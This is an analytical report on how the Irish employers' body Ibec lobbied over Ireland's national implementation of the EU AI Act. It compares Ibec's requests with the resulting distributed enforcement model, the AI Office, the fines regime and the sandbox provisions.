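# Ibec's lobbying on how Ireland implements the EU AI Act

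## Ibec and the decision Ireland had to make

On 16 July 2024 Ibec, the Irish Business and Employers Confederation, sent the Irish government a 30-page paper about the European Union's AI Act. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August, regulates artificial intelligence according to risk. EU lawmakers left each member state to decide which national bodies should enforce it. The paper, *Ibec priorities on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set out Ibec's views on which bodies should do this in Ireland and how.

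On 4 March 2025, the government chose a "distributed" model, in which existing regulators each enforce the Act in their own sector, and the Department of Enterprise (2025) named the first eight of them. A 2026 statute then added a coordinating body, the AI Office of Ireland. Ibec had asked for a hybrid of sector regulators and a central authority. Whether Ibec had much influence on the result is harder to establish than how closely the result matches this and Ibec's other requests, because plenty of other organisations were asking for similar things.

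The label "light touch" comes from critics. Music-industry witnesses told a parliamentary committee that Ireland has this reputation abroad, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026). In a 2024 paper, Ibec instead used the words "proportionate" and "pro-innovation", and asked for regulators with enough money, staff and technical skill.

### Whom Ibec represents

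Ibec is a lobby group and employers' body with members from across the economy. Ibec's *European AI Act* (2021), a position paper on the draft law, describes the organisation as Ireland's largest lobby group and says its members employ 70% of the private-sector workforce. That figure counts everyone who works for a member firm, and many of those firms may have no view on who should regulate AI. At the time, Ibec had 38 trade associations for particular industries, more than 240 employees, six offices around Ireland and one in Brussels. It also provides members with management training and services in human resources, workplace safety and employment law.

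A good part of Ibec's 2024 paper deals with issues other than enforcement, which reflects the breadth of its membership. The last two of the paper's 14 recommendations concern skills and public investment, including a new €500 million fund to speed up the use of digital technology between 2025 and 2030.

Technology Ireland, the association for technology companies within Ibec, made its own submission to the government in 2024, separate from Ibec's. On 25 April 2025, Technology Ireland (2025) welcomed the creation of a committee on artificial intelligence in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, chaired by Malcolm Byrne, a member of the lower house. In that statement, the association offered the committee its research and "perspectives" but took no position on who should enforce the AI Act.

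### What the Act left to Ireland

The AI Act bans a short list of practices and places its heaviest requirements for permitted uses on high-risk systems. These are either AI safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, or AI used for certain purposes in eight sensitive areas, including employment. Providers must show that high-risk systems conform to the rules before selling them, and public authorities monitor the systems afterwards. A lighter tier of systems must meet transparency rules, such as telling people when they are dealing with a machine. Most other AI faces few specific obligations. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules, which the European Commission enforces itself.

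Because the Act is an EU regulation, it binds companies in Ireland directly, without an Irish law to repeat its provisions. The Irish government could therefore choose which authorities would enforce the Act, but it could not exempt companies from their obligations. The Department of Enterprise's *Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) stated that member states would have no discretion in interpreting the provisions that apply to AI systems or to the firms that provide and deploy them.

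Ireland did have to provide the national bodies needed to implement the Act. The Act calls these "competent authorities". *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a study of the choices member states made, uses the term for notifying authorities, market surveillance authorities and the single point of contact.

| What each member state had to provide | Purpose | Original deadline |
|---|---|---|
| At least one notifying authority | Approves and monitors the organisations ("notified bodies") that test high-risk products before sale | 2 August 2025 |
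| At least one market surveillance authority | Checks AI systems on the market and acts against those that break the rules | 2 August 2025 |
| A single point of contact, where there are several market surveillance authorities | Deals with the public, other states and the EU | 2 August 2025 |
| Penalties | Gives the authorities sanctions to apply | 2 August 2025 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox | Lets firms develop or test AI under a regulator's guidance | 2 August 2026 |

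The companies' own obligations followed a different schedule. The bans applied six months after the Act entered into force, the rules for general-purpose models after 12 months, and everything else after 24 months by default. The Department's consultation paper gave 36 months for high-risk systems, but the Act allows that longer period only for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems for sensitive uses fell under the 24-month default.

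The choice of enforcers still mattered. A government decides how many people a regulator can hire, whether the regulator has other duties to weigh against enforcement, and how much guidance companies get before anyone investigates them. As a result, two countries with identical obligations can end up with quite different regulation. Lobbying in Dublin could affect these decisions, but a company that wanted lighter obligations had to lobby the EU institutions.

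### Ibec's first attempt, in 2021

In November 2021, while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the AI Act, Ibec sent EU lawmakers 36 recommendations on the Commission's draft. Ibec broadly welcomed the risk-based approach but tried to narrow it at many points. It wanted the definition of AI to exclude "simple supervised machine learning", arguing that the draft would cover ordinary statistical software. It wanted high-risk rules only where someone had demonstrated a gap in existing law. It also objected to the breadth of the employment category, and suggested that if lawmakers were worried about recruitment and dismissal, they should name those uses and exclude the rest of human resources.

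On enforcement, Ibec asked for a right to challenge whether an authority's demand for data and documents was necessary and proportionate. It also asked lawmakers to reconsider the compulsory registration of certain systems and to review the fines, which it pointed out were higher than those under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Other requests, by contrast, meant more work for the state. Ibec urged governments to give national authorities adequate resources, and it suggested that lawmakers require member states to set up sandboxes, which the draft had made optional. The final Act includes that requirement, but this is weak evidence of Ibec's influence, since the draft already provided for sandboxes and Ibec was only one participant in a very large European negotiation.

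By July 2024 lawmakers had fixed the definitions and risk categories, and Ibec turned to what was still undecided. It repeated the themes from 2021 that a national government could act on: resources for regulators, cooperation between them, and sandboxes. It also asked Ireland to avoid "gold-plating", meaning adding national requirements to the EU's.

### The 2024 consultation

The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment, which leads on the Act in Ireland, opened a public consultation on 21 May 2024, the day EU ministers adopted the law. It closed on 16 July, the date on Ibec's paper. The junior minister responsible, Dara Calleary, said in the department's *Minister Calleary urges public and businesses to have their say on AI* that he wanted to find the "most efficient and effective structure" for implementation.

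The Department asked four questions. The first was how to configure the competent authorities. The Department described options ranging from a centralised model to a distributed one, with trade-offs between them. The second was about overlaps with other EU digital laws. The third was how implementation could strengthen Ireland's position as a digital economy, attract investment and speed up innovation, and what "excellence in AI regulation" would look like. The fourth was about the aims of the national AI strategy, including public trust.

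These questions matter for judging Ibec's influence. When Ibec wrote at length about competitiveness and investment, it was answering the Department's third question as worded. The government had linked regulation to Ireland's appeal as a place to do business before any lobbyist replied.

The Department of Enterprise received 62 submissions, and its *Summary report of Submissions received in response to Public consultation* lists every respondent. At least ten were business associations, including Ibec, Technology Ireland, the American Chamber of Commerce and Scale Ireland, a body for start-ups. Microsoft, IBM, LinkedIn, Mastercard and Vodafone made their own submissions, as did consultancies such as EY and PwC. Respondents from outside business included three trade union bodies, the Social Democrats, several private individuals, universities, and regulators such as the Central Bank and ComReg,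 which oversees telecoms. The Department counted one civil society organisation. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, a state body, devoted much of its submission to the powers and funding of the bodies that would protect fundamental rights under the Act.

The Department of Enterprise found no clear consensus on the main question, though "many" respondents suggested a hybrid. It gave no tally and did not say who held which view, so its summary does not show how much weight the Department gave Ibec's paper.

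IBM's *The Implementation of the EU AI Act in Ireland* (2024) also recommends a hybrid, and shares some of Ibec's wording. Both papers describe existing authorities that "retain their specialised domain expertise" beside a central AI authority, and both call for an early sandbox in which regulators and others can work on "compliance, innovation, and developing best practices". One organisation may have borrowed from the other, or both may have worked from a shared draft. Whatever the explanation, the two submissions are not independent evidence of what business wanted, and if officials did adopt the idea, Ibec may not have been its author.

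### A regular seat at the table

Anyone can respond to a consultation, but Ibec also has a seat on the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum, which the government set up to help increase the use of digital technology in business. The forum first met in May 2022 and meets roughly every quarter. gov.ie's *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum* describes it as a place for government "to hear the views and perspectives of enterprise and experts". Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Stripe attend alongside start-up and small-business groups. Trade unions and civil liberties groups do not appear on the attendance lists.

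Erik O'Donovan represented Ibec at the forum's first meeting in 2022 and at nine or more meetings between February 2024 and July 2026, including those in June 2025 and in January, April and July 2026.

AI Act enforcement came up at several of the forum's meetings. In February 2024 an official outlined the Department's thinking on a sandbox. On 30 May, nine days after the consultation opened, Eamonn Cahill of the Department briefed members on the Act and told them that submissions from their organisations were "very welcome", according to the minutes (Department of Enterprise, *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum*, 2024). At the same meeting Ibec led a discussion on getting small firms to adopt AI. The minutes of the September 2024 meeting, the first after the consultation closed, have no item on enforcement.

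The more interesting meetings came after the government had chosen its model but before it had settled the details. In May 2025 Cahill told the forum that officials were still considering the mandate of a lead regulator, and were carefully considering advice from the government's AI Advisory Council to create a dedicated AI office. At the same meeting, Ibec presented a campaign to help businesses adopt AI and comply with the rules. By October 2025 the Department had plans to show for the AI Office of Ireland. Members welcomed the office's budget but thought it needed more staff and money, and they doubted that the Act would be workable by the August 2026 deadline. Niamh Smyth, by then the minister of state for AI, proposed making updates on the office a standing item at future meetings.

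Smyth also thanked the members for their input to a paper to the Commission in which Ireland called for an "ambitious" simplification of EU digital law. So through the forum, companies contributed to Ireland's position on the EU rules and got an early look at its plans for enforcing them. But the minutes attribute most remarks to members in general, and none of the comments on the AI Office can be traced to Ibec.

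Ibec also has access at a higher level. In June 2025, two of its representatives attended a separate Enterprise Forum with Peter Burke, the senior minister who had recommended the distributed model to the government three months earlier. The minutes show that they discussed the coming budget.

### What the lobbying register records

Irish law requires lobbyists to report their contacts with designated public officials, a category that includes ministers and senior civil servants. The purpose, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Regulation of lobbying* explains, is to let the public see who is communicating with those officials about policy and legislation. (Coimisiún na Meán is the media regulator.)

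Two of Ibec's returns concern AI. In one, Ibec reported an email and a submission with a covering letter, and described the submission as having "2 elements, AI and Data Bills". The description is too brief to identify the bills. If one of them was the Irish bill on enforcing the AI Act, Ibec had a second chance to press its case after 2024. In the other return, Ibec listed an email and its response to a consultation on the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which concerns the models that the Commission supervises. Neither return includes a meeting. No separate Ibec submission to the Department on the AI Act from 2025 has been found.

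Other groups lobbied too. The American Chamber of Commerce Ireland reported meeting Smyth about its white paper on AI. Digital Business Ireland, another member of the advisory forum, emailed officials to argue for an Irish AI office, which is close to what the government eventually created.

Critics of the industry also met politicians and officials. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties recorded meetings with three politicians in September 2025, including Malcolm Byrne, who chairs the parliamentary committee on AI. It also recorded a "brief meeting" on the sidelines of a conference with Jean Carberry, the senior official who represents Ireland on the EU's AI Board. Ibec attended three forum meetings with Carberry in 2024 alone.

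## Which bodies should enforce the Act

Ibec asked the government to "take a hybrid approach", but it used the term for two different systems. In one, which it called hub and spoke, existing regulators would keep responsibility for their own sectors, while a central AI authority would coordinate enforcement, build technical expertise, write guidance for companies and act as the single point of contact. In the other, one existing body would become Ireland's only market surveillance authority. It would put together teams of lawyers, technical specialists and sector experts for particular cases, and consult other regulators when necessary, such as the Central Bank on AI in financial services.

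Under hub and spoke, a bank would answer to the Central Bank for its AI, and a maker of medical devices would answer to the health products regulator. With a single authority, both would answer to the same body, and their existing regulators would only advise it. Ibec did not say which system it preferred, which made its request easy to satisfy. The government could have refused it outright only by choosing a single agency that consulted nobody or a group of regulators without any coordination.

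### The case for a hybrid

Ibec was fairly open about the trade-offs. Sector regulators know their industries, but they may fail to coordinate or may argue over who is in charge. A central authority coordinates better, but it may not understand each sector and could take longer to set up, which mattered given the August 2025 deadline. Ibec proposed to divide the work by type of question. The centre would handle technical issues that come up everywhere, such as bias and how to benchmark a model, and sector regulators would handle the uses they knew. (Ibec also gave the centre the code of practice for general-purpose models, but that is a job for the European AI Office.)

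Ibec gave medical devices as its example of a field where a sectoral approach is particularly important. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, likewise wanted companies to keep using the existing device rules to show that products containing AI are safe.

A hybrid can also combine the drawbacks of both models. A new central body takes time to create, and several regulators can still disagree about a case that touches two sectors. Ibec proposed a legal duty on regulators to cooperate, which might help with these disagreements.

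Other business groups wanted much the same structure. The American Chamber of Commerce and IBM both proposed a hub-and-spoke model. IBM's text shared wording with Ibec's, but IBM wanted the central authority to "deliver" the Act's enforcement provisions, while Ibec wanted it to "coordinate" them. Ireland ended up with a coordinator, which is closer to Ibec's text than to IBM's, though many others had also suggested one to the Department of Enterprise.

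### What the AI Act had already settled

Article 74 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already made existing sector regulators the default for a large share of high-risk AI. If AI is part of a product such as a lift or a medical device, the authority that already checks that product also checks the AI. Financial supervisors check the systems that banks and insurers use in providing financial services. A member state can choose a different authority in these two areas, but only in appropriate circumstances and if it ensures coordination with the usual one. For AI used in policing, border control and the courts, the state must choose a data protection authority or a body that meets equivalent conditions.

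Ibec's single-authority option would therefore have needed several exceptions to the defaults. It was possible, though. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for members of the Irish parliament, points out that Spain set up a dedicated agency that acts as both market surveillance authority and single point of contact. But a government that followed the defaults would have ended up with something close to the spokes of a hub-and-spoke model, though not necessarily its hub.

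An annex to Ibec's paper lists nine Irish bodies that already enforced EU product-safety law, and six of them are among the 15 authorities that Ireland eventually chose. This overlap doesn't show that Ibec influenced the choice, because the annex was describing who already did the job, and Article 74 would have led the government to the same bodies anyway.

Two questions remained fairly open: who should supervise sensitive uses with no default authority, such as recruitment and energy supply, and whether to have a central office. The AI Act requires a single point of contact but, as Lynch and Davis note, not specifically a national AI office. Lobbying could therefore make the most difference here, though the AI Advisory Council and Digital Business Ireland had also called for an office.

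### From eight authorities to fifteen

The government's March 2025 decision covered eight bodies: the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, the Health and Safety Authority, the Health Products Regulatory Authority, the telecoms regulator ComReg, the Commission for Railway Regulation and the Marine Survey Office. It left the choice of a lead regulator for later. *Irish Government publishes General Scheme of AI Bill*, a summary by the law firm Matheson, dates a second decision to 22 July.

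| Date | Step | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | Government decision | Chose the distributed model and eight authorities |
| 22 July 2025 | Government decision | Added five authorities and confirmed the distributed model |
| 25 July 2025 | Designation regulations | Gave the first eight their legal status |
| 16 September 2025 | Department's announcement | Listed all 15 authorities |
| 4 February 2026 | General Scheme | Set out the planned law, including the AI Office |
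| 19 June 2026 | Bill | Reduced the AI Office's planned role |
| 21 July 2026 | President's signature | Made the Bill law |
| 31 July 2026 | Commencement | Brought almost all of the law into operation and established the AI Office |

The five additions were the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, the Health Service Executive, the National Transport Authority and the Workplace Relations Commission. Most cover uses outside product safety. According to Mondaq's *Ireland Publishes Blueprint for National AI Enforcement*, the Workplace Relations Commission supervises AI in employment, the utilities regulator supervises it in energy, and the Health Service Executive supervises certain uses in public health services and emergency triage. The ministers for enterprise and transport bring the total to 15.

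Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, signed the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* eight days before the EU deadline. The regulations gave legal status to the first eight authorities and made Burke the temporary single point of contact. The five additions had to wait for an amendment. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026) reports that an order designating further authorities took effect on 31 July 2026. That was ten months after the Department had announced the full list.

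Ibec had warned that a central body could take longer to set up than a system built on existing regulators, and it did. Ireland met the 2025 deadline using regulators it already had, but needed another year to create the AI Office.

For example, the Health Products Regulatory Authority approves and monitors the notified bodies that test medical devices containing AI, checks the devices once they are on the market, and receives notice of serious incidents involving them. A manufacturer therefore deals mainly with a regulator it already knows. Ibec wanted this arrangement, and Article 74 provides for it by default.

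Ibec also wanted the organisations that already test products to be able to test AI without a "burdensome redesignation process", so that companies could keep working with testers who know their industry. In a footnote it acknowledged that the AI Act implies some redesignation, so Ireland could at best make the process quick. The 2025 regulations divide the approval of testing organisations (notified bodies) among the Health Products Regulatory Authority, ComReg and the two ministers, according to the type of product. They do not exempt existing testers from redesignation.

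### A coordinator without power to enforce

The General Scheme, an outline that a parliamentary committee examines before officials draft a bill, designated the AI Office as both the single point of contact and a market surveillance authority. *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, explains that the government treated the second designation as a technical step needed for the contact role, and that the Office would have had no sector of its own to supervise.

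The Bill dropped the AI Office's designation as a market surveillance authority. The law firm William Fry saw a legal problem in this, because the Office is to be the single point of contact, which Article 70(2) of the AI Act requires to be a market surveillance authority. The order of 31 July may have fixed the problem, if the Office is among the authorities it added. But to enforce the Act, the Office would also need responsibility for some AI products, because a regulator's powers to inspect and seize apply only to the products assigned to it.

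In the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*, the Oireachtas gave the Office the job of coordinating the authorities "to encourage consistent implementation" of the EU rules. The Office also helps regulators share information, supports their joint investigations and gives them access to technical and legal expertise. It promotes innovation and AI literacy, and may run a sandbox. None of these functions allows it to order a regulator to open a case or to overrule a regulator's decision to close one.

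The Office will at least be well informed. Regulators must send it copies of the serious incident notifications they receive and of their annual reports to the European Commission, and must tell it when they let a high-risk system onto the market before the usual checks are complete. It must keep a register of serious incidents and of banned practices found in Ireland. The public can also complain to the Office about breaches of the AI Act. The Office makes an initial assessment and can then pass the complaint to the right regulator.

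William Fry describes the Office's influence as "coordinative, advisory, and reputational". This is closer to the statute than McCann FitzGerald's description of the Office as the effective "AI regulator" of Ireland, which overstates its role. If two regulators disagree about who should investigate a recruitment tool that also processes health data, the Office can bring them together, but its listed functions don't let it decide for them.

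This arrangement is recognisably Ibec's hub-and-spoke model, including its emphasis on coordination. It also provides for central expertise, but Ibec had wanted the central body to lead on technical questions, and the Office only has to help other authorities get access to expertise.

### "One door" for companies

On 6 May 2026 Erik O'Donovan, Ibec's head of digital economy policy, made an opening statement to the Oireachtas Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, which was examining the General Scheme, an outline of the planned legislation. According to a machine-generated transcript, Ibec accepted the distributed model but asked for "one door" for firms, formal cooperation between regulators, and harmonised powers. Accepting the model was a small concession, since Ibec had offered a distributed system with a coordinator as one option in 2024.

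The Bill appeared six weeks later, and the Oireachtas passed it without amendment, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). The committee that heard Ibec had not yet published its report when Lynch and Davis finished their briefing on 23 June, the day before the main debate was due to begin. Any effect the hearings had on the text must therefore have come while officials were drafting the Bill.

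Ibec partly got the single point of contact it wanted. The AI Office is the contact point for the public, for regulators and for the Commission, so a company that does not know whom to ask can start there. But the company still has to deal with its sector regulator on compliance, and William Fry advises companies whose AI is used in several regulated fields to expect to deal with more than one authority. For example, a company with a recruitment tool and a credit-scoring system could have to deal with both the Workplace Relations Commission and the Central Bank.

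The 2026 Act's requirements for cooperation between regulators are weaker than Ibec had asked for. In 2024 Ibec wanted an "overarching duty of co-operation", and it wanted the government to make two existing groups of regulators consult on and publish a yearly work programme. The Act instead requires the AI Office to set up a forum where the authorities can cooperate and exchange information.

Regulators can also choose to sign cooperation agreements with each other or with the Office. An agreement must let each regulator share information and hold off acting when another is already dealing with a matter, which could spare companies from parallel investigations. The parties must publish it. A regulator's use of its powers remains valid even if it ignores the agreement.

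The Act comes closest to Ibec's position on harmonised powers. It gives all the market surveillance authorities a common set of investigative powers, including inspecting premises and demanding records. The procedures for imposing fines are less uniform. Most authorities use a new procedure with an independent adjudicator, but the Central Bank keeps its existing one and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission gets its own.

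The *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* brought almost everything into operation on 31 July but held back two entries in the list of authorities that can use the new procedure. In the list that Lynch and Davis reproduce, these entries are Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator, and the Data Protection Commission, so neither could use the new route to a fine when it started. Also in July, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) promised further legislation in the autumn, partly to reflect changes in EU law.

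### How independent the AI Office is

Civil society groups and the state's human rights body were more concerned about who would control the Office. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties questioned its independence before the parliamentary committee on AI, when the plan was to house it in the Department of Enterprise. William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations* reports that the committee took up the concern and recommended that the Office have enough independence, expertise and resources to avoid conflicts with the state's other aims. On 13 May 2026, a week after Ibec's appearance, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission told the enterprise committee that the General Scheme risked creating oversight that was not independent enough (*Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation*,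 2026).

The government answered that the Office would be a separate statutory body. When the government approved the Bill for publication, Burke called the Office a "strong, independent institution" in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The Act makes the Office a separate legal entity and states that it is independent in performing its functions.

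The same Act limits that independence by letting the minister direct the Office in writing to comply with government policy on AI. The Office must obey, but the minister has to lay a copy of each direction before parliament and cannot use one to interfere with fines, the coordination of regulators and their joint investigations, or regulators' access to expertise. Directions can still cover functions such as promoting innovation and raising public awareness, where they are less likely to affect any particular company.

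The minister has more everyday influence through appointments and funding. The minister appoints all seven board members, normally from candidates the Public Appointments Service recommends, but the first board did not have to go through that process. The minister could also choose the first chief executive directly. Paul Byrne, who took the job, came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The minister must consent to the appointment of later chief executives and to staff numbers, and the Office depends on the minister for its annual funding. The law forbids Byrne to question the merits of government policy when he appears before a parliamentary committee.

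The critics had a point, but the Office's limited role makes the problem less serious. A minister who wanted to protect a company from enforcement would gain little by pressuring a body that cannot investigate or fine anyone. Making ministers themselves enforcers is a more direct problem. The AI Act requires national competent authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, and one of Ireland's authorities is the Minister for Enterprise, whose department is also responsible for attracting technology companies to the country.

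## How regulators should use their powers

In its 2024 paper, Ibec also made requests about how regulators should use their powers. The government could grant some of these by leaving provisions out of the law. Ibec had less success with requests that called for new duties, staff or money.

### Gold-plating

Ibec wanted national rules that did not "extend or diverge from EU rules". It argued that this would give companies legal certainty and put Irish businesses on equal terms with competitors elsewhere in the single market. In a footnote, it also advised the government against revising Irish consumer law in response to AI, since the Consumer Rights Act 2022 already covered free digital services and the EU was reviewing its own rules.

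Ibec asked the government not to add national rules to those in the AI Act. The case against this is that EU laws are compromises, and a national parliament may want to protect people where the compromise is weak. The Act leaves some room for this by letting member states, for example, adopt laws that are more favourable to workers whose employers use AI, or restrict remote biometric identification more tightly. Elsewhere a national rule would risk conflicting with the Act, which applies directly as an EU regulation, so the government had little freedom to add most of the rules Ibec opposed.

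When the government approved the Bill for publication, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said the Bill "does not add to the obligations placed on regulated entities". The Department had promised the same in a February 2025 assessment of the effects on small firms, which Lynch and Davis quote. In its consultation paper of May 2024, two months before Ibec wrote, it had already ruled out any national discretion in interpreting companies' obligations, so Ibec can take little credit for this position.

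The Department's statement is accurate about obligations. Under the 2026 Act, an inspector can serve a "contravention notice", an order to correct an infringement, only for breaches of listed articles of the EU AI Act. Ireland did add consequences for companies that break the EU rules or resist an investigation.

### Fines and offences

The maximum fines are the EU's, and Ireland adopted them unchanged:

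| Infringement | Maximum fine for larger companies (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned AI practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaching most other obligations | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies. A firm with a turnover of €5 million could pay at most €350,000 for a banned practice, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay €700 million. Ireland added a €1 million cap on fines for public bodies.

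The criminal offences also come from Irish law. EU lawmakers required member states to set penalties and other enforcement measures but left much of the detail to them. According to Lynch and Davis, anyone who obstructs an inspector can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €250,000. A provider can face up to six months in prison for refusing to hand over documentation or training data, or for refusing to hand over source code when the AI Act's conditions for demanding it are met. Managers can be personally liable if they consented to an offence or wilfully neglected to prevent it, though having taken all reasonable steps is a defence.

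Six months is also the maximum sentence for ignoring an order to take a banned system off the market, so obstructing an inspector is the more serious crime. A company that ignored such an order would still risk the €35 million fine, and its regulator could ask the High Court to intervene.

In 2021 Ibec asked EU lawmakers for a right to challenge demands for data. The 2026 Act's section on access to data and source code provides no appeal, although a company could still seek judicial review. A regulator may also publish a notice of suspected non-compliance before anyone has decided whether the company broke the rules, and such a notice could damage a start-up more than a modest fine would.

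Some of this is arguably gold-plating, because a manager in Ireland could face prison for conduct that would only bring a fine elsewhere. But a regulator with no sanction for obstruction would struggle to carry out inspections, and the duties to cooperate come from EU law.

The procedure for imposing fines gives companies a good deal of protection. Under the route that the Oireachtas created for most regulators, a case goes through these steps:

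1. An inspector sends the company a notice with the grounds and evidence for the suspicion, and the company can respond.
2. If the inspector still believes there was an infringement, and the regulator consents, the inspector refers the case to the AI Office, which assigns an adjudicator.
3. The company gets at least 30 working days to make written submissions to the adjudicator, who decides on the balance of probabilities and proposes a fine.
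4. The regulator decides whether to adopt a finding against the company. It must adopt a finding in the company's favour.
5. The company has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it does not, the regulator must ask the court to confirm the decision.

No fine takes effect until the High Court has confirmed it, and the court can reduce a fine that is manifestly disproportionate. Data protection fines in Ireland also need a court's confirmation, so AI companies are not getting special treatment. The requirement means that a regulator needs time and lawyers to fine anyone, even a company that does not contest the case.

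### A duty to consider innovation

Ibec wanted regulators to have "clear statutory duties to have regard for innovation, competitiveness, and growth" when they supervise companies and enforce the rules. A regulator with such a duty must consider these things but need not put them first.

Suppose a company sells a recruitment tool with incomplete technical documentation. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, an inspector could order the company to complete the documents by a certain date or to withdraw the tool. With an innovation duty, the regulator would have to consider how a withdrawal would affect the company, its customers and competition in the market. It might then order the company to complete the documents rather than withdraw the tool, or give it more time. The duty could not make a banned system legal, but the company could also argue in court that the regulator had failed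 to consider innovation properly.

Ibec argued that the AI Act gives authorities a "dual mandate" to reduce risks and enable responsible innovation. This has some basis, since Article 1 lists "supporting innovation" among the law's purposes, along with protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. But supporting innovation is a purpose of the law as a whole, pursued partly through sandboxes and help for small firms. That doesn't mean a regulator should weigh economic growth in each enforcement decision.

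A better argument for the duty is that regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because they get blamed for harm they failed to prevent but almost never for a useful product that nobody launched. The main objection is that losses to companies are easier to see than harm to individuals. A company can put a figure on the investment it would lose, but when a faulty tool rejects job applicants, the harm is spread across many people, most of whom will never know about it.

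The Oireachtas did not give this duty to the regulators that enforce the AI Act. The 2026 Act's general obligations for market surveillance authorities and its rules on investigations and fines do not mention innovation, competitiveness or growth as things to consider. An adjudicator must set fines that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and must consider factors such as the gravity of the infringement and the size of the company. The 2026 Act also amends the laws that govern the telecoms and competition regulators, but Lynch and Davis describe those changes as adding enforcement tasks.

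One of the AI Office's functions is to "promote and foster AI innovation and literacy", but innovation is not on the list of matters the Office must have regard to in its work. That list covers coherent and consistent implementation, and the government's policies, which could bring in competitiveness indirectly. Ireland gave the job of promoting innovation to a body without enforcement powers, whereas Ibec had wanted regulators to consider innovation when using their powers. Of all Ibec's requests about regulators' conduct, this one would probably have changed enforcement the most.

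### The sandbox

A company that enters a regulatory sandbox agrees a time-limited plan with an authority. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it under the AI Act for infringements in the sandbox. The company remains liable for any damage it causes to others.

Ibec wanted the government to mandate a sandbox "well ahead" of the EU deadline. It thought a sandbox would give companies legal certainty, help regulators learn about the technology, and get AI systems to market faster, especially those from Irish firms "big and small alike". It cited initiatives in Spain and Denmark as examples, as well as the UK data protection regulator's sandbox for personal data.

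But supervising a handful of companies closely in a sandbox takes up specialists who could otherwise write guidance for everyone or investigate complaints. The companies that get in also gain an advantage over those that don't, so it matters who gets priority. The AI Act requires member states to give priority to small firms, including start-ups. According to Lynch and Davis, the General Scheme provided for this but the Bill did not. The omission probably gives Ibec's larger members little advantage, because the EU requirement still binds Ireland and ministerial regulations can set the selection criteria.

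The AI Office, which is supposed to run Ireland's sandbox, came into existence two days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Under the 2026 Act, the Office "may" establish one or more sandboxes, and the minister may make regulations to provide for them. If a sandbox involves personal data, the Office must include the Data Protection Commission in supervising it.

The digital omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, seems to have moved the deadline for sandboxes. Lynch and Davis give the deadline as August 2026 when they discuss the Bill, but their timetable of the amended rules lists sandboxes under 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether an Irish sandbox has opened since the Office began work. Whatever the deadline, Ireland did not provide the early sandbox that Ibec wanted.

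Companies can also test high-risk systems for sensitive uses in real conditions outside a sandbox, for up to six months, which can be extended once. They apply to the regulator for their sector. If the regulator refuses, the company can ask an independent person to review the decision. The reviewer can recommend that the regulator reconsider but cannot overturn the decision.

### Testing bodies and guidance

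Ibec asked for existing testing organisations to be spared a burdensome redesignation. If their approval is slow, products that need an outside test before sale have to wait. MedTech Europe made a similar case for medical devices, and suggested extending the scope of testers' existing approvals and letting them keep their identification numbers.

A body with long experience of testing pacemakers may know little about training data or discrimination, so the AI Act requires a check that existing testers are independent and competent for this new work. Ibec wanted to lighten this check. But it also pointed out that these organisations have traditionally evaluated physical products and would "need to acquire new skills", which is a good reason for the check.

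On guidance, Ibec wanted regulators to "double down on scalable compliance solutions", such as codes, seals and certifications, alongside oversight. This would especially suit small firms, because a company without a legal department may break a rule only because it misunderstood it. Guidance can become a problem if a regulator treats it as a substitute for enforcement, or if the companies with the most staff to spare shape it. Ibec did not ask regulators to delay enforcement until guidance was ready.

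The AI Act allows national authorities to give guidance, especially to small firms. The 2026 Act adds fairly little. It requires the AI Office to raise public awareness of the EU rules, but sector regulators have no general duty to publish guidance and need not warn a company before investigating it. They can use a contravention notice to tell a company to fix a problem instead of fining it.

### Staff and money

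Ibec quoted the AI Act's requirement that authorities have "adequate technical, financial and human resources". It wanted funding for the regulators, the government departments involved and sandboxes. This suggests that Ibec did not simply want weak regulation, since the easiest way to get that is to leave the regulator short of staff.

Companies have commercial reasons to want a well-funded regulator. They get answers faster, and its staff are more likely to understand their products. The request is also compatible with a fairly business-friendly approach, since the regulator could spend the extra money on guidance and sandboxes and do few inspections. But the specialists who explain the rules could also help the regulator detect violations.

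The 2026 Act does not guarantee the AI Office a budget or a set number of staff. The enterprise minister "may" advance money each year, with the consent of the minister for public expenditure. The Office can also engage consultants. The Act therefore does not settle the concern about staff and money that members of the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum raised in October 2025.

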